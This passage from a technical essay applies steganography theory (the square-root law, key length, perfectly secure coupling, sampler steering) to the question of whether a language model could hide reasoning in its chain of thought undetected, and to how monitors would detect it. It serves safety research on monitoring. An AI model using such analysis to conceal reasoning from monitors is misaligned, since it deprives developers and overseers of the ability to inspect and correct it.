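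In Ker's main theorem, only the monitor learns. He also briefly considers a hider who learns from samples and adapts, and says the result is rather different. We would expect a difference, since better estimates let the hider reduce the mismatch.

### A key that grows with the payload

The law also assumes that the monitor doesn't know which positions carry the payload, so Alice and Bob need a secret key to agree on them. If Alice picks an ordered list of 1,000 positions out of 10,000, with every list equally likely, they need to share about 13,200 bits to identify it, which is 13 times the length of the payload. Sharing a short key and using software to expand it into a list of positions would be more practical.

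A short key limits how many lists are possible, so a monitor that knows how the software works can try them all. Ker proved in 2009 that a square-root law holds only if the key grows at least in proportion to the payload.

Suppose Alice uses a 20-bit key to hide her 1,000 bits among the 10,000 wording choices. The monitor expands each of the roughly one million possible keys into a set of positions and counts the "can"s there. The right key gives about 500. In an innocent text, every key gives about 600, with a standard deviation of about 15. If the monitor flags any text where some key gives 510 or fewer, it will flag less than 1% of innocent texts and catch about 75% of the texts with payloads. Counting over the whole text caught only about 39% at a similar false alarm rate.

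The contrast is greater in longer texts. In a million choices, the square-root law allows 10,000 bits, and counting over the whole text still catches the payload about 39% of the time. But with the right key, the monitor now counts about 5,000 "can"s where an innocent text would have about 6,000. That gap is 20 standard deviations, so the monitor will find the payload practically every time.

The chance that m innocent positions look like a payload falls exponentially with m, while a k-bit key gives the monitor 2^k lists to try. In this example, each bit of key can protect only about 34 bits of payload. With a fixed-length key, the safe payload eventually stops growing, however long the text is.

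This result applies to a monitor with unlimited computing power. No computer could try every 128-bit key, so a key of that length might protect a much larger payload in practice, just as short keys protect long messages in ordinary encryption. But the key has to be secret, which is doubtful for a model that its developer can copy and rerun.

Hiding without a secret key is also vulnerable to a warden who alters the text to destroy a possible message. Li and Craver (2011) show in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the number of errors needed to ruin such a channel grows no faster than √n. Spreading the message over a longer cover therefore makes it more fragile, because the warden has to damage a smaller fraction of the text.

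### Payloads that grew faster in photographs

The clearest experimental departure from the law comes from photographs. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024), in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, studied a hider who spreads a payload over many images and uses a steganography detector to decide how much to put in each. The monitor combines evidence from all the images. In experiments with up to 16,000 images, the safe payload grew roughly as n^0.85, where n is the number of images. At that rate, a hundred times as many images can safely hold about 50 times the payload, compared with 10 times under the square-root law.

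The hider in these experiments estimates how strongly the detector will respond to a payload in each image, then fills the images that produce the weakest responses. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, attribute the result to images that hardly affect the detector's output even when full. A larger collection contains more of these images, including some that affect the output even less.

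This breaks the assumption of one rule for all elements, but uneven hiding is not enough by itself to change the exponent. For independent elements with change rates βᵢ and Fisher information Iᵢ, the divergence is approximately

D ≈ ½ Σ βᵢ²Iᵢ.

The best the hider can do is to make each βᵢ proportional to 1/Iᵢ, which allows a payload of

√(2D Σ 1/Iᵢ)

bits, at one bit per position used. If every Iᵢ is above some minimum, the sum can't grow faster than n, and the payload still follows the square root. The hider only gains a better root rate by avoiding risky places. The exponent rises if Iᵢ comes so close to zero in so many places that the sum outgrows n.

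Dworetzky and Fridrich give a formula for a simple hider who fills the safest images completely. Let F(x) be the proportion of images for which the squared change in the detector's output is below x. If F(x) is proportional to x^b for small x, the safe payload grows as n^(1/(1+b)), which is the square-root law when b = 1. (They write β for b, but their β is not a change rate.) A payload exponent of 0.85 corresponds to b ≈ 0.18, so lowering x by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the number of images below it by a factor of only about 3.4.

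The experiments that gave 0.85 favored the hider, because the hider and the monitor used the same detector and the hider therefore knew exactly what the monitor would overlook. When the two used different detectors, both the exponent and the constant generally fell, whichever side had the better detector. In Dworetzky and Fridrich's model, a parameter θ measures this mismatch. The images the hider selects look to the monitor as though they came from a pool n^θ times as large as the safest group. Their equations imply that the exponent falls to (1 − θ)/(1 + b), so a θ of 0.1 would reduce it from 0.85 to about 0.77.

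If one neural network fails to detect a hidden message in an image, another test may still detect it. The square-root law covers every possible test, while the 0.85 exponent describes particular detectors over a limited range of n. But real monitors also use particular detectors, and the 0.85 result shows that a theorem about long covers can be a poor guide at practical sizes. Similarly, *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* (2019) tried to use Ker's extension of the law to methods that adapt to an image's content, and found that its limit didn't appear to be tight enough at realistic cover sizes.

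### What fixes the exponent

The exponent is one half because the monitor has to detect a shift proportional to the number of changes against chance variation that grows as the square root of length. Assumptions that affect only the size of the shift or the chance variation change the root rate but not the exponent. The exponent itself is different if changes can be made without causing a shift, if some other variation hides the shift, or if the monitor finds a test whose result barely depends on chance.

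The table gives the growth in safe payload without the extra logarithm from coding.

| Departure from the assumptions | Growth of the safe payload |
|---|---|
| Neighbours depend on each other, but the source forgets exponentially | √n, with a different root rate |
| The hider avoids risky places, and no place is arbitrarily safe | √n, with a higher root rate |
| The monitor learns from samples in proportion to n | √n, with a higher root rate |
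| The monitor has a much smaller number of samples, s | n/√s |
| Some places come arbitrarily close to being safe | Can exceed √n; about n^0.85 in the image experiments |
| The mismatch shrinks as 1/√n, or careful selection removes it | n |
| Innocent texts differ permanently in their average frequencies, and the monitor can't tell which kind it has | n |
| Changes produce something innocent text never contains | None |
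| The key has a fixed length and the monitor can try every key | None beyond a certain size |

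## Does natural language satisfy the assumptions?

Natural language breaks the assumption of short memory, because a word can depend on something thousands of words earlier. But the safe payload still grows as the square root of length if the monitor can compute the same token probabilities as the model. Reasoning text also contains far fewer real choices than tokens, which makes the safe payload smaller at every length. Variation in normal text across topics and authors is a bigger problem for the square-root law, because a monitor that can't correct for it may miss a payload that grows in proportion to the text's length.

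### How far back a text depends on itself

In the earlier example, writers repeated their last choice between "can" and "is able" 80% of the time, so knowing one choice gives 0.28 bits of information about the next. This quantity, called mutual information, falls to about 0.00003 bits for choices 10 places apart and about a billionth of a bit for choices 20 places apart. The Markov proof relies on this exponential decay. Under a power law, dependence shrinks by a fixed factor each time the distance is multiplied by ten, so it fades much more slowly.

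Henry Lin and Max Tegmark proved in 2017 that mutual information decays exponentially in Markov chains of this kind. They also showed that a source that builds text in layers, as a grammar builds sentences out of phrases, can produce power-law decay. They found roughly power-law decay in samples of real text.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the mutual information between pairs of characters in a large collection of web pages. After a steep drop over the first 5 to 10 characters, it fell in proportion to d^(−0.12), where d is the distance between the characters. At that rate, a tenfold increase in distance reduces the mutual information by only 24%. In Wikipedia articles, the mutual information was lower and seemed to fall faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

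Pairs of characters show only a small part of the dependence, because a whole page of earlier text can help predict the next word. Claude Shannon studied this in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. He concluded that the uncertainty stops falling after about 100 letters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data and argued that the total entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length. The entropy per letter would then fall towards zero in long texts.

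Hilberg's square root has a different origin from the one in steganography. But if he was right, n letters of text contain only about √n bits of unpredictability, so even a perfect hiding scheme could not hide more than that. Łukasz Dębowski later restated the conjecture so that it doesn't require the entropy per letter to vanish. In his version, the mutual information between two neighbouring blocks of text grows as a power of their length.

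Language models have made this much easier to test. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) had four open models predict short passages from 500 books and 500 scientific documents, varying how much preceding text the models could see. The predictions kept improving through twelve doublings of the context, with no sign of levelling off. The information shared by neighbouring blocks of text grew as a power of block length, with an exponent between 0.56 and 0.66.

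No Markov chain with a fixed memory can produce this growth in shared information. In the "can" example, two neighbouring blocks share 0.28 bits whether they contain ten choices or a million, because the past affects the future only through the last choice. Lufkin and colleagues also shuffled chunks of the earlier text while leaving the nearest chunk in place. The shared information then grew more slowly, so the order of distant text matters as well as its vocabulary.

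Some kinds of text behave differently. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy of poetry seems to plateau. Lufkin and colleagues found that in computer code, each doubling of the context helps about equally up to roughly 1,000 bytes, and less after that. For proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that the benefit peaks at a few hundred bytes. Neither study measured chains of thought, and a chain of thought about programming may resemble code more than a novel.

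### What long memory does to the proof

The Markov proof has the monitor count pairs of neighbouring symbols, and it requires chance variation in the count to grow no faster than √n. If the correlation between choices falls with distance d as d^(−a), with a below 1, the standard deviation of a simple count grows as n^(1−a/2). For weak dependence, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the figure for web pages would imply a ≈ 0.06. Chance variation would then grow as n^0.97, almost as fast as the shift caused by a fixed rate of changes. A payload growing as n^0.97 could evade a monitor that only counted.

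A better monitor can use a language model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "can" a 70% chance in a particular context. The monitor adds 0.3 to its score if "can" appears there and subtracts 0.7 if it doesn't. In innocent text, the expected contribution is zero at every position, whatever came before, so the contributions are uncorrelated even though the words are correlated. The standard deviation of the total can't exceed ½√n, however far back the dependence between words reaches. A payload that consistently raises or lowers the probabilities by an amount proportional to β still shifts the total by an amount proportional to nβ, so the monitor will catch any payload that grows faster than √n.

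The proof also has to show that a small enough payload is safe. Long memory makes this harder when someone hides the payload by editing a finished text, because changing one word can leave later words that no longer fit. A language model avoids this problem because it chooses each new token based on everything it has already written, including the altered tokens.

The KL divergence of the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, given the text so far. Suppose the model independently picks a small random fraction β of the n positions and uses probabilities there that differ from those of innocent text. If it never writes tokens that would be extremely unlikely in innocent text, each position adds at most a fixed multiple of β². The total is then at most a multiple of nβ², the same as for independent bits. The square-root law therefore doesn't need the Markov assumption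 for a model writing one token at a time.

The law still requires every token that the hider uses to be possible in innocent text. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar assumption in deriving the law for images and other media whose elements depend on their neighbours. A language model gives every token some probability, but the software that samples from it may discard the least likely ones. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. If a discarded token appears in the transcript, a monitor that knows the setting and the probabilities can detect it immediately.

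A well-informed monitor benefits from long memory if the hider uses less context than innocent text does. If the hider chooses each word by looking only at the last page, the divergence per token equals the amount by which earlier pages would have reduced the entropy. If that reduction is 0.01 bits per token, the divergence over 10,000 tokens is 100 bits, which is far too much to protect the hider. A monitor that reads one page at a time would miss this evidence. But a model hiding something in its own chain of thought can normally see the whole transcript, so the monitor doesn't have this advantage.

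### Most tokens leave little choice

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freedom a reasoning model has at each token. The model, Qwen3-8B, is open and produced more than a million tokens in response to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. If the unit is nats, as is usual in machine learning, this is roughly the entropy of a choice in which one option has a 99.9% chance. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats, or 0.97 bits, which is slightly less than that of a fair coin toss.

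The nearly forced tokens were often word endings, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions. The least predictable tokens included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", where the argument can change direction. Ten thousand tokens with this distribution have at least 1,900 bits of entropy, but the more predictable half contributes at most 73 bits. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 60% of tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy.

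This changes what n should mean in the square-root law. Suppose a hider writes random payload bits where the model picks one of two words 99.9% of the time. The Fisher information I there is about 250, compared with 0.042 for the 60% choice in the earlier example. Since the safe total depends on the sum of 1/I, one 60% choice contributes as much to that sum as about 6,000 nearly forced ones.

The effective length of a chain of thought is therefore closer to its number of free choices than to its number of tokens. If a fifth of the tokens are free, a text of 10,000 tokens has 2,000 choices. If these were all like the choice between "can" and "is able", the hider could fit about 450 bits at a gap of 2 standard deviations, rather than 1,000. Fitting 1,000 bits would take 50,000 tokens. As long as the proportion of free tokens stays the same, the number of hidden bits still grows with the square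 root of the text's length, but with a smaller constant.

Using these choices need not disrupt the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that less than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan the solution, while many only vary the phrasing or the details of a calculation. A hider could leave the planning tokens alone and still have most of the free choices. Leaving them alone could matter because Wang and colleagues found that making the model less random at its high-entropy tokens hurt its accuracy much more than doing so at other tokens.

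### Bits per 10,000 tokens, and how training changes them

Entropy limits how much any scheme can hide, even a perfect one, and training tends to reduce entropy. Reinforcement learning, the usual training for reasoning models, concentrates probability on the tokens that led to correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. If these values are in nats, as assumed earlier, the limit fell from about 2,700 bits per 10,000 tokens to about 1,000.

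Developers often try to prevent this, because a model that always writes the same thing stops discovering better solutions. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes adjusting training to keep entropy near 0.2. When the developers sampled less randomly during training, entropy could fall almost to zero within about 100 steps.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under many settings. Entropy usually collapsed, but changing one limit on the training updates was enough to prevent it. In another run, they kept entropy near its starting level, and the model did better on the AIME than one whose entropy had collapsed. Learning to reason therefore does not inevitably impose a low ceiling on hidden content. Entropy also collapsed more on the kind of prompt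 used in training than on other kinds, so a model trained on mathematics may keep more freedom when it writes about something else.

Ordinary training to follow instructions also reduces the number of choices a model has at each token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of choices per token, which is 2 when two tokens are equally likely and 1 when only one is possible. Instruction-trained models had between a half and a fifth as many as the models they were made from. At the start of an answer, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2.

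| Model and setting | Reported value | Entropy in bits per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics | 20% of tokens above 0.672 | At least 1,900 |
| Search agent before reinforcement learning | 0.188 | 2,700 |
| The same agent after 250 steps | 0.070 | 1,000 |
| Reasoning model with entropy held up in training | About 0.2 | 2,900 |
| Instruction-trained model, start of answer | 1.2 effective choices | 2,600 |
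| Model before instruction training, start of answer | 12 effective choices | 36,000 |

The last two rows show what the totals would be if the freedom at the start of an answer lasted for 10,000 tokens. If the first four values are in bits rather than nats, their totals would be 0.69 times as large. The models are small or mid-sized research models, so the figures for the largest commercial models could differ.

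Yang and colleagues found that the number of effective choices often keeps falling as an answer gets longer, which could affect the exponent. If free choices accumulated only as n^0.9, for example, the safe payload would grow as n^0.45. If the decline levels off, only the constant changes. They also found that inserting unexpected text makes the model less predictable again, so an agent that keeps receiving new tool results may not become as predictable as a model writing alone.

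### Choices that are almost even

Random payload bits fit some word choices better than others. If the model is equally likely to write either of two words, replacing its choice with a random bit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a text has many two-way choices whose probabilities vary smoothly, with the more likely word at 60% in some places, 52% in others and 50.1% in a few. A hider who knows these probabilities can limit the payload to choices within a small distance δ of 50%.

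The number of usable choices is then proportional to nδ. Each adds a divergence of at most about 2δ², so the total divergence is proportional to nδ³. To keep that total fixed, δ has to shrink only as n^(−1/3), so the payload can grow as n^(2/3). A text a hundred times as long could carry about 22 times the payload, instead of 10 times. This is the exception that Dworetzky and Fridrich found in collections of images, with their exponent b equal to one half.

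Model-written text seems to have plenty of near-even choices. *HE-SNR* (2026) examined the answers to 5,000 mathematics questions, using four models without instruction training. The entropies clustered at the values for one, two and three equally likely options. The cluster at two is slightly misleading as a sign of exactly even choices, because a 55–45 choice has more than 99% of the entropy of an even one. But the n^(2/3) growth only requires the choices to vary smoothly through the even point, not an unusual number of exactly even ones.

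### When normal text keeps changing

A monitor also needs a baseline to compare a transcript with. Lufkin and colleagues report that the differences in entropy between documents, and between passages, are many times larger than the change from giving any one passage extra context. A monitor that compared every transcript with a single average would therefore find large differences unrelated to hidden content.

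The effect of these differences on the law depends on how long they last. In the earlier example, the differences between writers were permanent, so the payload could grow in proportion to length. Suppose instead that the rate for "can" changes with the topic, once every 1,000 choices, with the same standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A text with a million choices covers 1,000 topics, and their differences mostly average out. A change rate of 0.1 then produces a gap of about 9 standard deviations, compared with 20 if the rate for "can" never varied.

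The hider has to cut the payload to about 22,000 bits to bring the gap back to 2. That is roughly twice the limit for a source with a constant rate, but it still grows as √n when the text covers more topics. Variation within a transcript therefore changes the constant in front of √n, while variation that lasts for the whole transcript can change the exponent.

Long memory and variation between texts may be partly the same thing. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains the slow fall in entropy by supposing that a reader is still working out which grammar produced the text. Scheibner and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which all the words in a text depend on a shared hidden variable. They point out that this variable would have to explain a great deal, because the remaining entropy is less than half a bit per character.

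If this explanation is right, reading more of a transcript helps a monitor infer what kind of source produced it. But that transcript may already contain a payload. If the payload makes "can" slightly rarer throughout, the monitor may mistake the lower rate for the writer's normal usage, and more text would only reinforce the error.

In a chain of thought, unlike in human writing, the network, the prompt and the text so far determine the probability of every next token. A monitor therefore avoids the problem of an unknown author if it can compute those probabilities for an honest version of the model, but not if it has to learn what is normal from other prompts.

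### Tests on text

Experiments with text have mostly kept the payload per message or per word fixed and measured how detection improves with more text. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015), in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, tested CoverTweet, a program that hides bits in tweets by replacing words and phrases with paraphrases. They trained their detector on some users and tested it on others. Given one tweet hiding a single bit and one hiding nothing, it would rank the first as more suspicious 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With batches of 100 tweets from the same user, the figure was 96%.

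If the evidence follows a bell curve, 55% corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between tweets with and without a payload. Under the theory behind the square-root law, a hundred times as much text should increase the gap tenfold, which would raise the figure to 90%. The observed 96% corresponds to a gap about 14 times the original. Taken at face value, this implies that the safe payload grows as n^0.43, slightly more slowly than the square root. The estimate is very rough because it rests on two measurements, and a small error in the first would change it considerably.

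The same study shows how wrong assumptions about normal text can defeat a monitor. When the researchers trained the detector on tweets that CoverTweet had altered automatically and tested it on tweets where a person had chosen the most natural wording, its accuracy fell as the batches got larger. In the doctoral thesis *Hashing, Pooling and Coding*, Wilson (2016) argues that findings from images apply equally to language. In the thesis, the hider also used coding to put changes where they were least noticeable, and the batch attack no longer worked.

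Tests on machine-written text have used texts much shorter than a chain of thought. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024), detectors built from language models were less than 80% accurate on texts of fewer than 10 tokens, at least 90% accurate on those of more than 20, and 100% accurate on those of more than 70. *OD-Stega* (2024) reports better detection at 100 tokens than at 25, and attributes it to small differences that accumulate. Both results fit the prediction that hiding at a fixed rate eventually fails, but they don't show how fast the payload would have to shrink to avoid detection. In *TS-CNN* (2018), however, longer text helped one version of a detector but hurt another.

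The usual way of reporting results makes the exponent easy to overlook. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) gives bits per token as the standard measure of capacity and detector accuracy as a measure of security, but bits per token is misleading for imperfect schemes. No one appears to have published a direct measurement of the exponent for chains of thought, which would require finding, for each length, the largest payload that keeps detection at the same level.

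*A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* ran this test on photographs. When the payload followed the √n log n rule, the detector's accuracy fell from 69% on the smallest images to 62% on images with four times as many pixels. The researchers then adjusted the payload until a second detector was about 76% accurate at every size. Over a 16-fold increase in pixels, the payload grew 11.6-fold, an exponent of 0.88. Such results need to be read with caution, because the exponent reflects how well one neural network uses a larger image, and a better detector might have required the payload to grow more slowly.

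## When can the payload grow in proportion to length, and could a language model achieve that?

The payload can grow in proportion to length if the hiding scheme is perfectly secure, meaning that text with a payload has exactly the same distribution as text without one. The entropy of the text is then the only limit. Software that picks a language model's tokens can meet this condition almost exactly. This is harder for a model that reasons to itself, because it normally doesn't pick its own tokens and its developer can inspect everything it might use as a key. It might still match its usual text closely enough for the payload to grow in proportion to length over an ordinary chain of thought, as long as the monitor reads only the text.

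### Hiding without changing the statistics

Suppose an innocent writer chooses between "can" and "is able to" 10,000 times in a text, using each equally often and making each choice independently. The bits of an encrypted message also look like fair coin tosses, so a hider can use one bit to make each choice. The text then carries 10,000 hidden bits and has the same statistics as an innocent text. With a million choices, the hider can send a million bits at no extra risk of detection.

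Suppose an innocent writer picks "can" 60% of the time. Replacing the choices with message bits would make "can" too rare, but a hider who knows the 60% figure can use a code that produces "can" exactly 60% of the time. Each choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so 10,000 choices can carry up to about 9,700 bits. The hider in the earlier example, who wrote message bits directly, could hide only 1,000 bits at a gap of 2 standard deviations.

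Wang and Moulin (2007) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the payload can grow in proportion to the cover's length under perfect security if the cover's elements are independent. In some earlier perfectly secure schemes, the number of hidden bits per element fell towards zero as the cover grew. If the sender writes the text from scratch and the warden only reads it, the largest possible payload per element equals the entropy per element.

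They also calculated limits for a sender who must edit an existing cover and for a warden who alters the message. If the cover is a series of fair coin tosses and the sender may change at most 10% of them, the sender can still hide 0.47 bits per toss with perfect security. If the sender can write freely but the warden changes up to 20% of the tosses, the limit is 0.28 bits per toss. The payload is proportional to length in both cases, so neither editing nor interference is enough to produce a square-root law, which comes from a mismatch in the statistics.

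The match has to hold for the whole text. Cachin also offered a weaker definition of perfect security, which only required the divergence per symbol to fall towards zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total divergence could still grow without limit, in which case the warden would eventually detect the payload.

### How much difference it makes

The square-root law allows a payload of r√n bits, where r is the root rate, while perfect security allows up to hn bits, where h is the entropy rate. The table compares them for two pairs of values. The first pair uses round numbers, r = 1 and h = 0.5. The second is closer to the earlier examples, in which a fifth of the tokens offered a choice like "can" versus "is able", and reasoning models had an entropy of about 0.1 to 0.3 bits per token.

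| Length in tokens | r√n with r = 1 | hn with h = 0.5 | r√n with r = 4.5 | hn with h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 450 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 50,000 | 1,423 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 4,500 | 200,000 |

With the round numbers, perfect security allows 50 times the payload of the square-root law at 10,000 tokens and 500 times at a million. With the second pair, the ratios are only about 4 and 44. Ideal coding would also raise the square-root figures severalfold. So which law applies may not matter very much for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, but it matters a great deal for an agent that writes a million.

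### Monitors with limited computing power

Perfect security protects a hider even from a monitor with unlimited computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford asked in *Provably Secure Steganography* what a hider needs if the monitor can only run feasible computations, an approach they first presented in 2002.

They define security through a game. The monitor knows the hiding method and everything the sender has written so far. It can draw samples of innocent text, may be able to calculate their probabilities, and chooses the messages the sender must hide. It then receives either innocent texts or texts that contain those messages, and has to say which. The only other thing it doesn't know is the key. A scheme is secure if every feasible monitor reports hidden messages almost equally often in the two cases.

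Hopper and colleagues proved that a sender who can draw samples of innocent text can hide messages securely if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, so most experts assume they exist. The ability to produce innocent text is also necessary, because any program that hides messages securely can be used to generate convincing innocent text.

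A key of fixed length is enough in this setting, because the monitor can't try every key as it could in Ker's proof.

The proofs require a perfect source of innocent text that can return to the same point and independently draw another continuation. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human writer may not be able to do this, and that a real warden would exploit that. A language model can easily redraw, since ordinary software can rerun the same prompt with new random numbers. The text must also keep having more than one plausible continuation, so long stretches of nearly forced tokens add little to the payload.

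A monitor can also be weak because it always applies the same test. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats the safe payload as dependent on both the detector and the channel. In one of its examples, the detector flags any binary string with more ones than zeros. About half of all strings pass, so a sender who knows the rule loses only about one bit of payload, however long the string is. The payload therefore grows in proportion to length, even though another detector may easily tell the hidden strings from innocent ones.

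### Senders who can only draw samples

A sender who doesn't know the probabilities can still draw innocent texts until one matches the message, at a cost that doubles with each extra bit. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that no sender who is limited to drawing samples can do much better. They call each unit that the sender draws a document. To hide w bits per document reliably and securely, the sender must draw at least about

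2^w / (2e)

samples per document, where e is about 2.718. That is about 190 samples for 10 bits, 190,000 for 20 bits and 200 million for 30 bits.

The proof covers two kinds of sender. The first outputs only documents it has drawn from the source, so it has to keep drawing until one fits the message. The second sometimes outputs a document it hasn't drawn, but it knows too little about the source to be sure that an innocent writer could have produced that document. A well-informed monitor will often catch this second sender.

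The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of bits in each document, not with the total payload. A sender can therefore split a long text into many short documents and hide a little in each, so that the payload and the number of draws both grow in proportion to length. Suppose each sentence is a document of 20 tokens and carries one bit, which takes about two draws. A text of 10,000 tokens then carries 500 bits and takes about 1,000 draws, while a text of a million tokens carries 50,000 bits and takes about 100,000.

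The lower bound therefore limits efficiency but doesn't restore the square-root law. It also doesn't apply to senders who know more about the source than they could learn from samples. Dedić and colleagues note that schemes using such knowledge can be much more efficient.

### Why generative models revived the theory

For many years, these results had little practical use because nobody could specify the distribution of real photographs or emails. Wang and Moulin noted that a sender with complete freedom wouldn't need an existing cover, but they thought working without one was highly impractical for large sets of messages because real covers have complicated distributions.

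Generative models made it practical. *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (2018) pointed out that some of these models can supply the samples that the theory requires. Models that produce one element at a time, as language models do, also give the exact probability of each element. The innocent distribution is then the model's normal output distribution.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) extended perfect security to any distribution that the sender and reader know. The paper proved that a hiding scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it is a coupling of messages and texts. A coupling links two random quantities while leaving the distribution of each unchanged. The encrypted message still looks like coin tosses and the text still looks like ordinary output, but someone with the key can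 work out one from the other.

They tested their method by hiding random 80-bit messages in the output of the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The divergence per token was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger on these models, yet generally hid fewer bits per bit of entropy, so perfect security did not require a smaller payload. GPT-2 dates from 2019, but the theorem applies to any model whose probabilities the sender and reader can compute.

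Other methods also come close to the entropy ceiling. For example, *SparSamp* (2025) describes an earlier language-model-based method whose payload approaches the entropy of the text for long messages. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues makes some errors and is slow with a vocabulary as large as a language model's.

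Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that statistical detection may be of little use if Cachin's assumptions hold. They say the main limits of their work are two of these assumptions, that the monitor only reads the text and that the sender and reader know its exact distribution.

### Is a model's own text a perfect cover?

No theorem settles whether a network could do the same thing for itself while it reasons. Published results can be used to argue either side, and most of these arguments have a reasonable reply.

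A person hiding messages in emails has to imitate a distribution that nobody can write down. A model writing its own chain of thought seems to avoid this problem, because the innocent text it has to match is what it would have written anyway.

But if a model always hides something, it is unclear what it would have written with nothing to hide. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that defining a distribution of benign reasoning is circular, because it requires first identifying the transcripts with hidden content. They add that normal reasoning varies so much between models and training methods that one model may be a poor guide to another.

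A monitor without a trustworthy baseline may be unable to notice a change. Perfect security can also be trivial: if every transcript from a model contains hidden reasoning, the transcripts match the model's usual output exactly, and the divergence between them is zero. The divergence is informative only if the monitor can compare the model with a version that doesn't hide reasoning, or with the model's own behaviour on tasks that don't call for hidden reasoning.

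Hidden reasoning also differs from the encrypted messages that the schemes assume. Those messages look like coin tosses, while the third step of a particular sum has the same answer every time. Suppose a model writes "can" when some intermediate bit is 1 and "is able" when it is 0. Over thousands of different problems, each phrase might appear half the time. But if the monitor reruns one problem 20 times, the same phrase appears in every run. A model that chose evenly at random would produce 20 matching runs about once in 500,000 attempts.

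To avoid such a pattern, the model would have to encode the same result differently in each run. The prompt and the weights don't change between runs, so the variation would have to come from the text sampled so far, which the monitor can read. But a reasoning model rarely follows exactly the same steps twice, so the monitor would often struggle to find matching places to compare.

### The sampler sits outside the model

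In the formal definition used by *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025), the model supplies only the probabilities, and a separate step draws each token. The provably secure schemes hide the message in that step, so the network itself doesn't have to encode the message and needs no information about it. *STEAD* (2026), for example, is a scheme for diffusion language models, which refine a text over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right. Its security depends on replacing only the sampling function and leaving the model's probabilities unchanged.

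A model in ordinary use doesn't control the sampling step, and it can't choose or see the random numbers. It also can't draw several versions of a sentence and keep the one that fits a payload, unless it writes the rejected drafts into the transcript. The experiments with GPT-2 therefore show what an outside program can do with a model's probabilities, not what a model can do by itself.

A model can steer the sampler, however, so the sampler isn't an absolute barrier. If the model puts 99.9% of the probability on one token, the sampler will almost always pick it. A network that computes a hidden bit could therefore favour whichever word encodes that bit.

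Steering shows up in the model's word probabilities. Suppose a model that isn't hiding anything would choose evenly between two words, which is 1 bit of entropy. A model recording a hidden bit puts 90% on the matching word. The sampler picks the other word 10% of the time, so a reader learns only 0.53 bits on average. If the hidden bits look random, a monitor that reads only the text still sees both words equally often. A monitor that sees the probabilities finds 90% and 10% instead of 50% each. The entropy at that point has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47, a drop equal to the 0.53 bits the reader learns.

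The two figures match because of how information theory defines shared information:

hidden bits per token = H(token) − H(token | payload).

The first term is the entropy for someone who doesn't know the payload. The second is the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which already reflect any payload the network computes from the prompt and the text. Under that assumption, each hidden bit lowers the entropy of those probabilities by one bit. To hide 5,000 bits in 10,000 tokens at h = 0.5, the model would have to give each token it writes a probability of 1. This is a calculation, not a measurement of any real model.

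A developer can record these probabilities, but an outsider who sees only the transcript cannot. If the developer also had the exact probabilities of an honest version, it could compare the two sets directly. Chance variation would then no longer conceal the payload, so even a payload within the square-root law's limit could be detected.

Seeing the probabilities gives the monitor better evidence, but it still needs a baseline, and an exact honest version of the model is hard to get. An earlier version may differ for many innocent reasons. Low entropy isn't suspicious by itself, since *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports a general trend of decreasing entropy in language models. A model that hid 100 bits in a text with 2,000 bits of entropy would lower the total by only 5%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary confidence.

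### What the model knows about its own probabilities

To match a distribution exactly, a hider must know it exactly. In one sense, a language model meets this condition better than any human writer could, because it is built to compute the distribution's probabilities.

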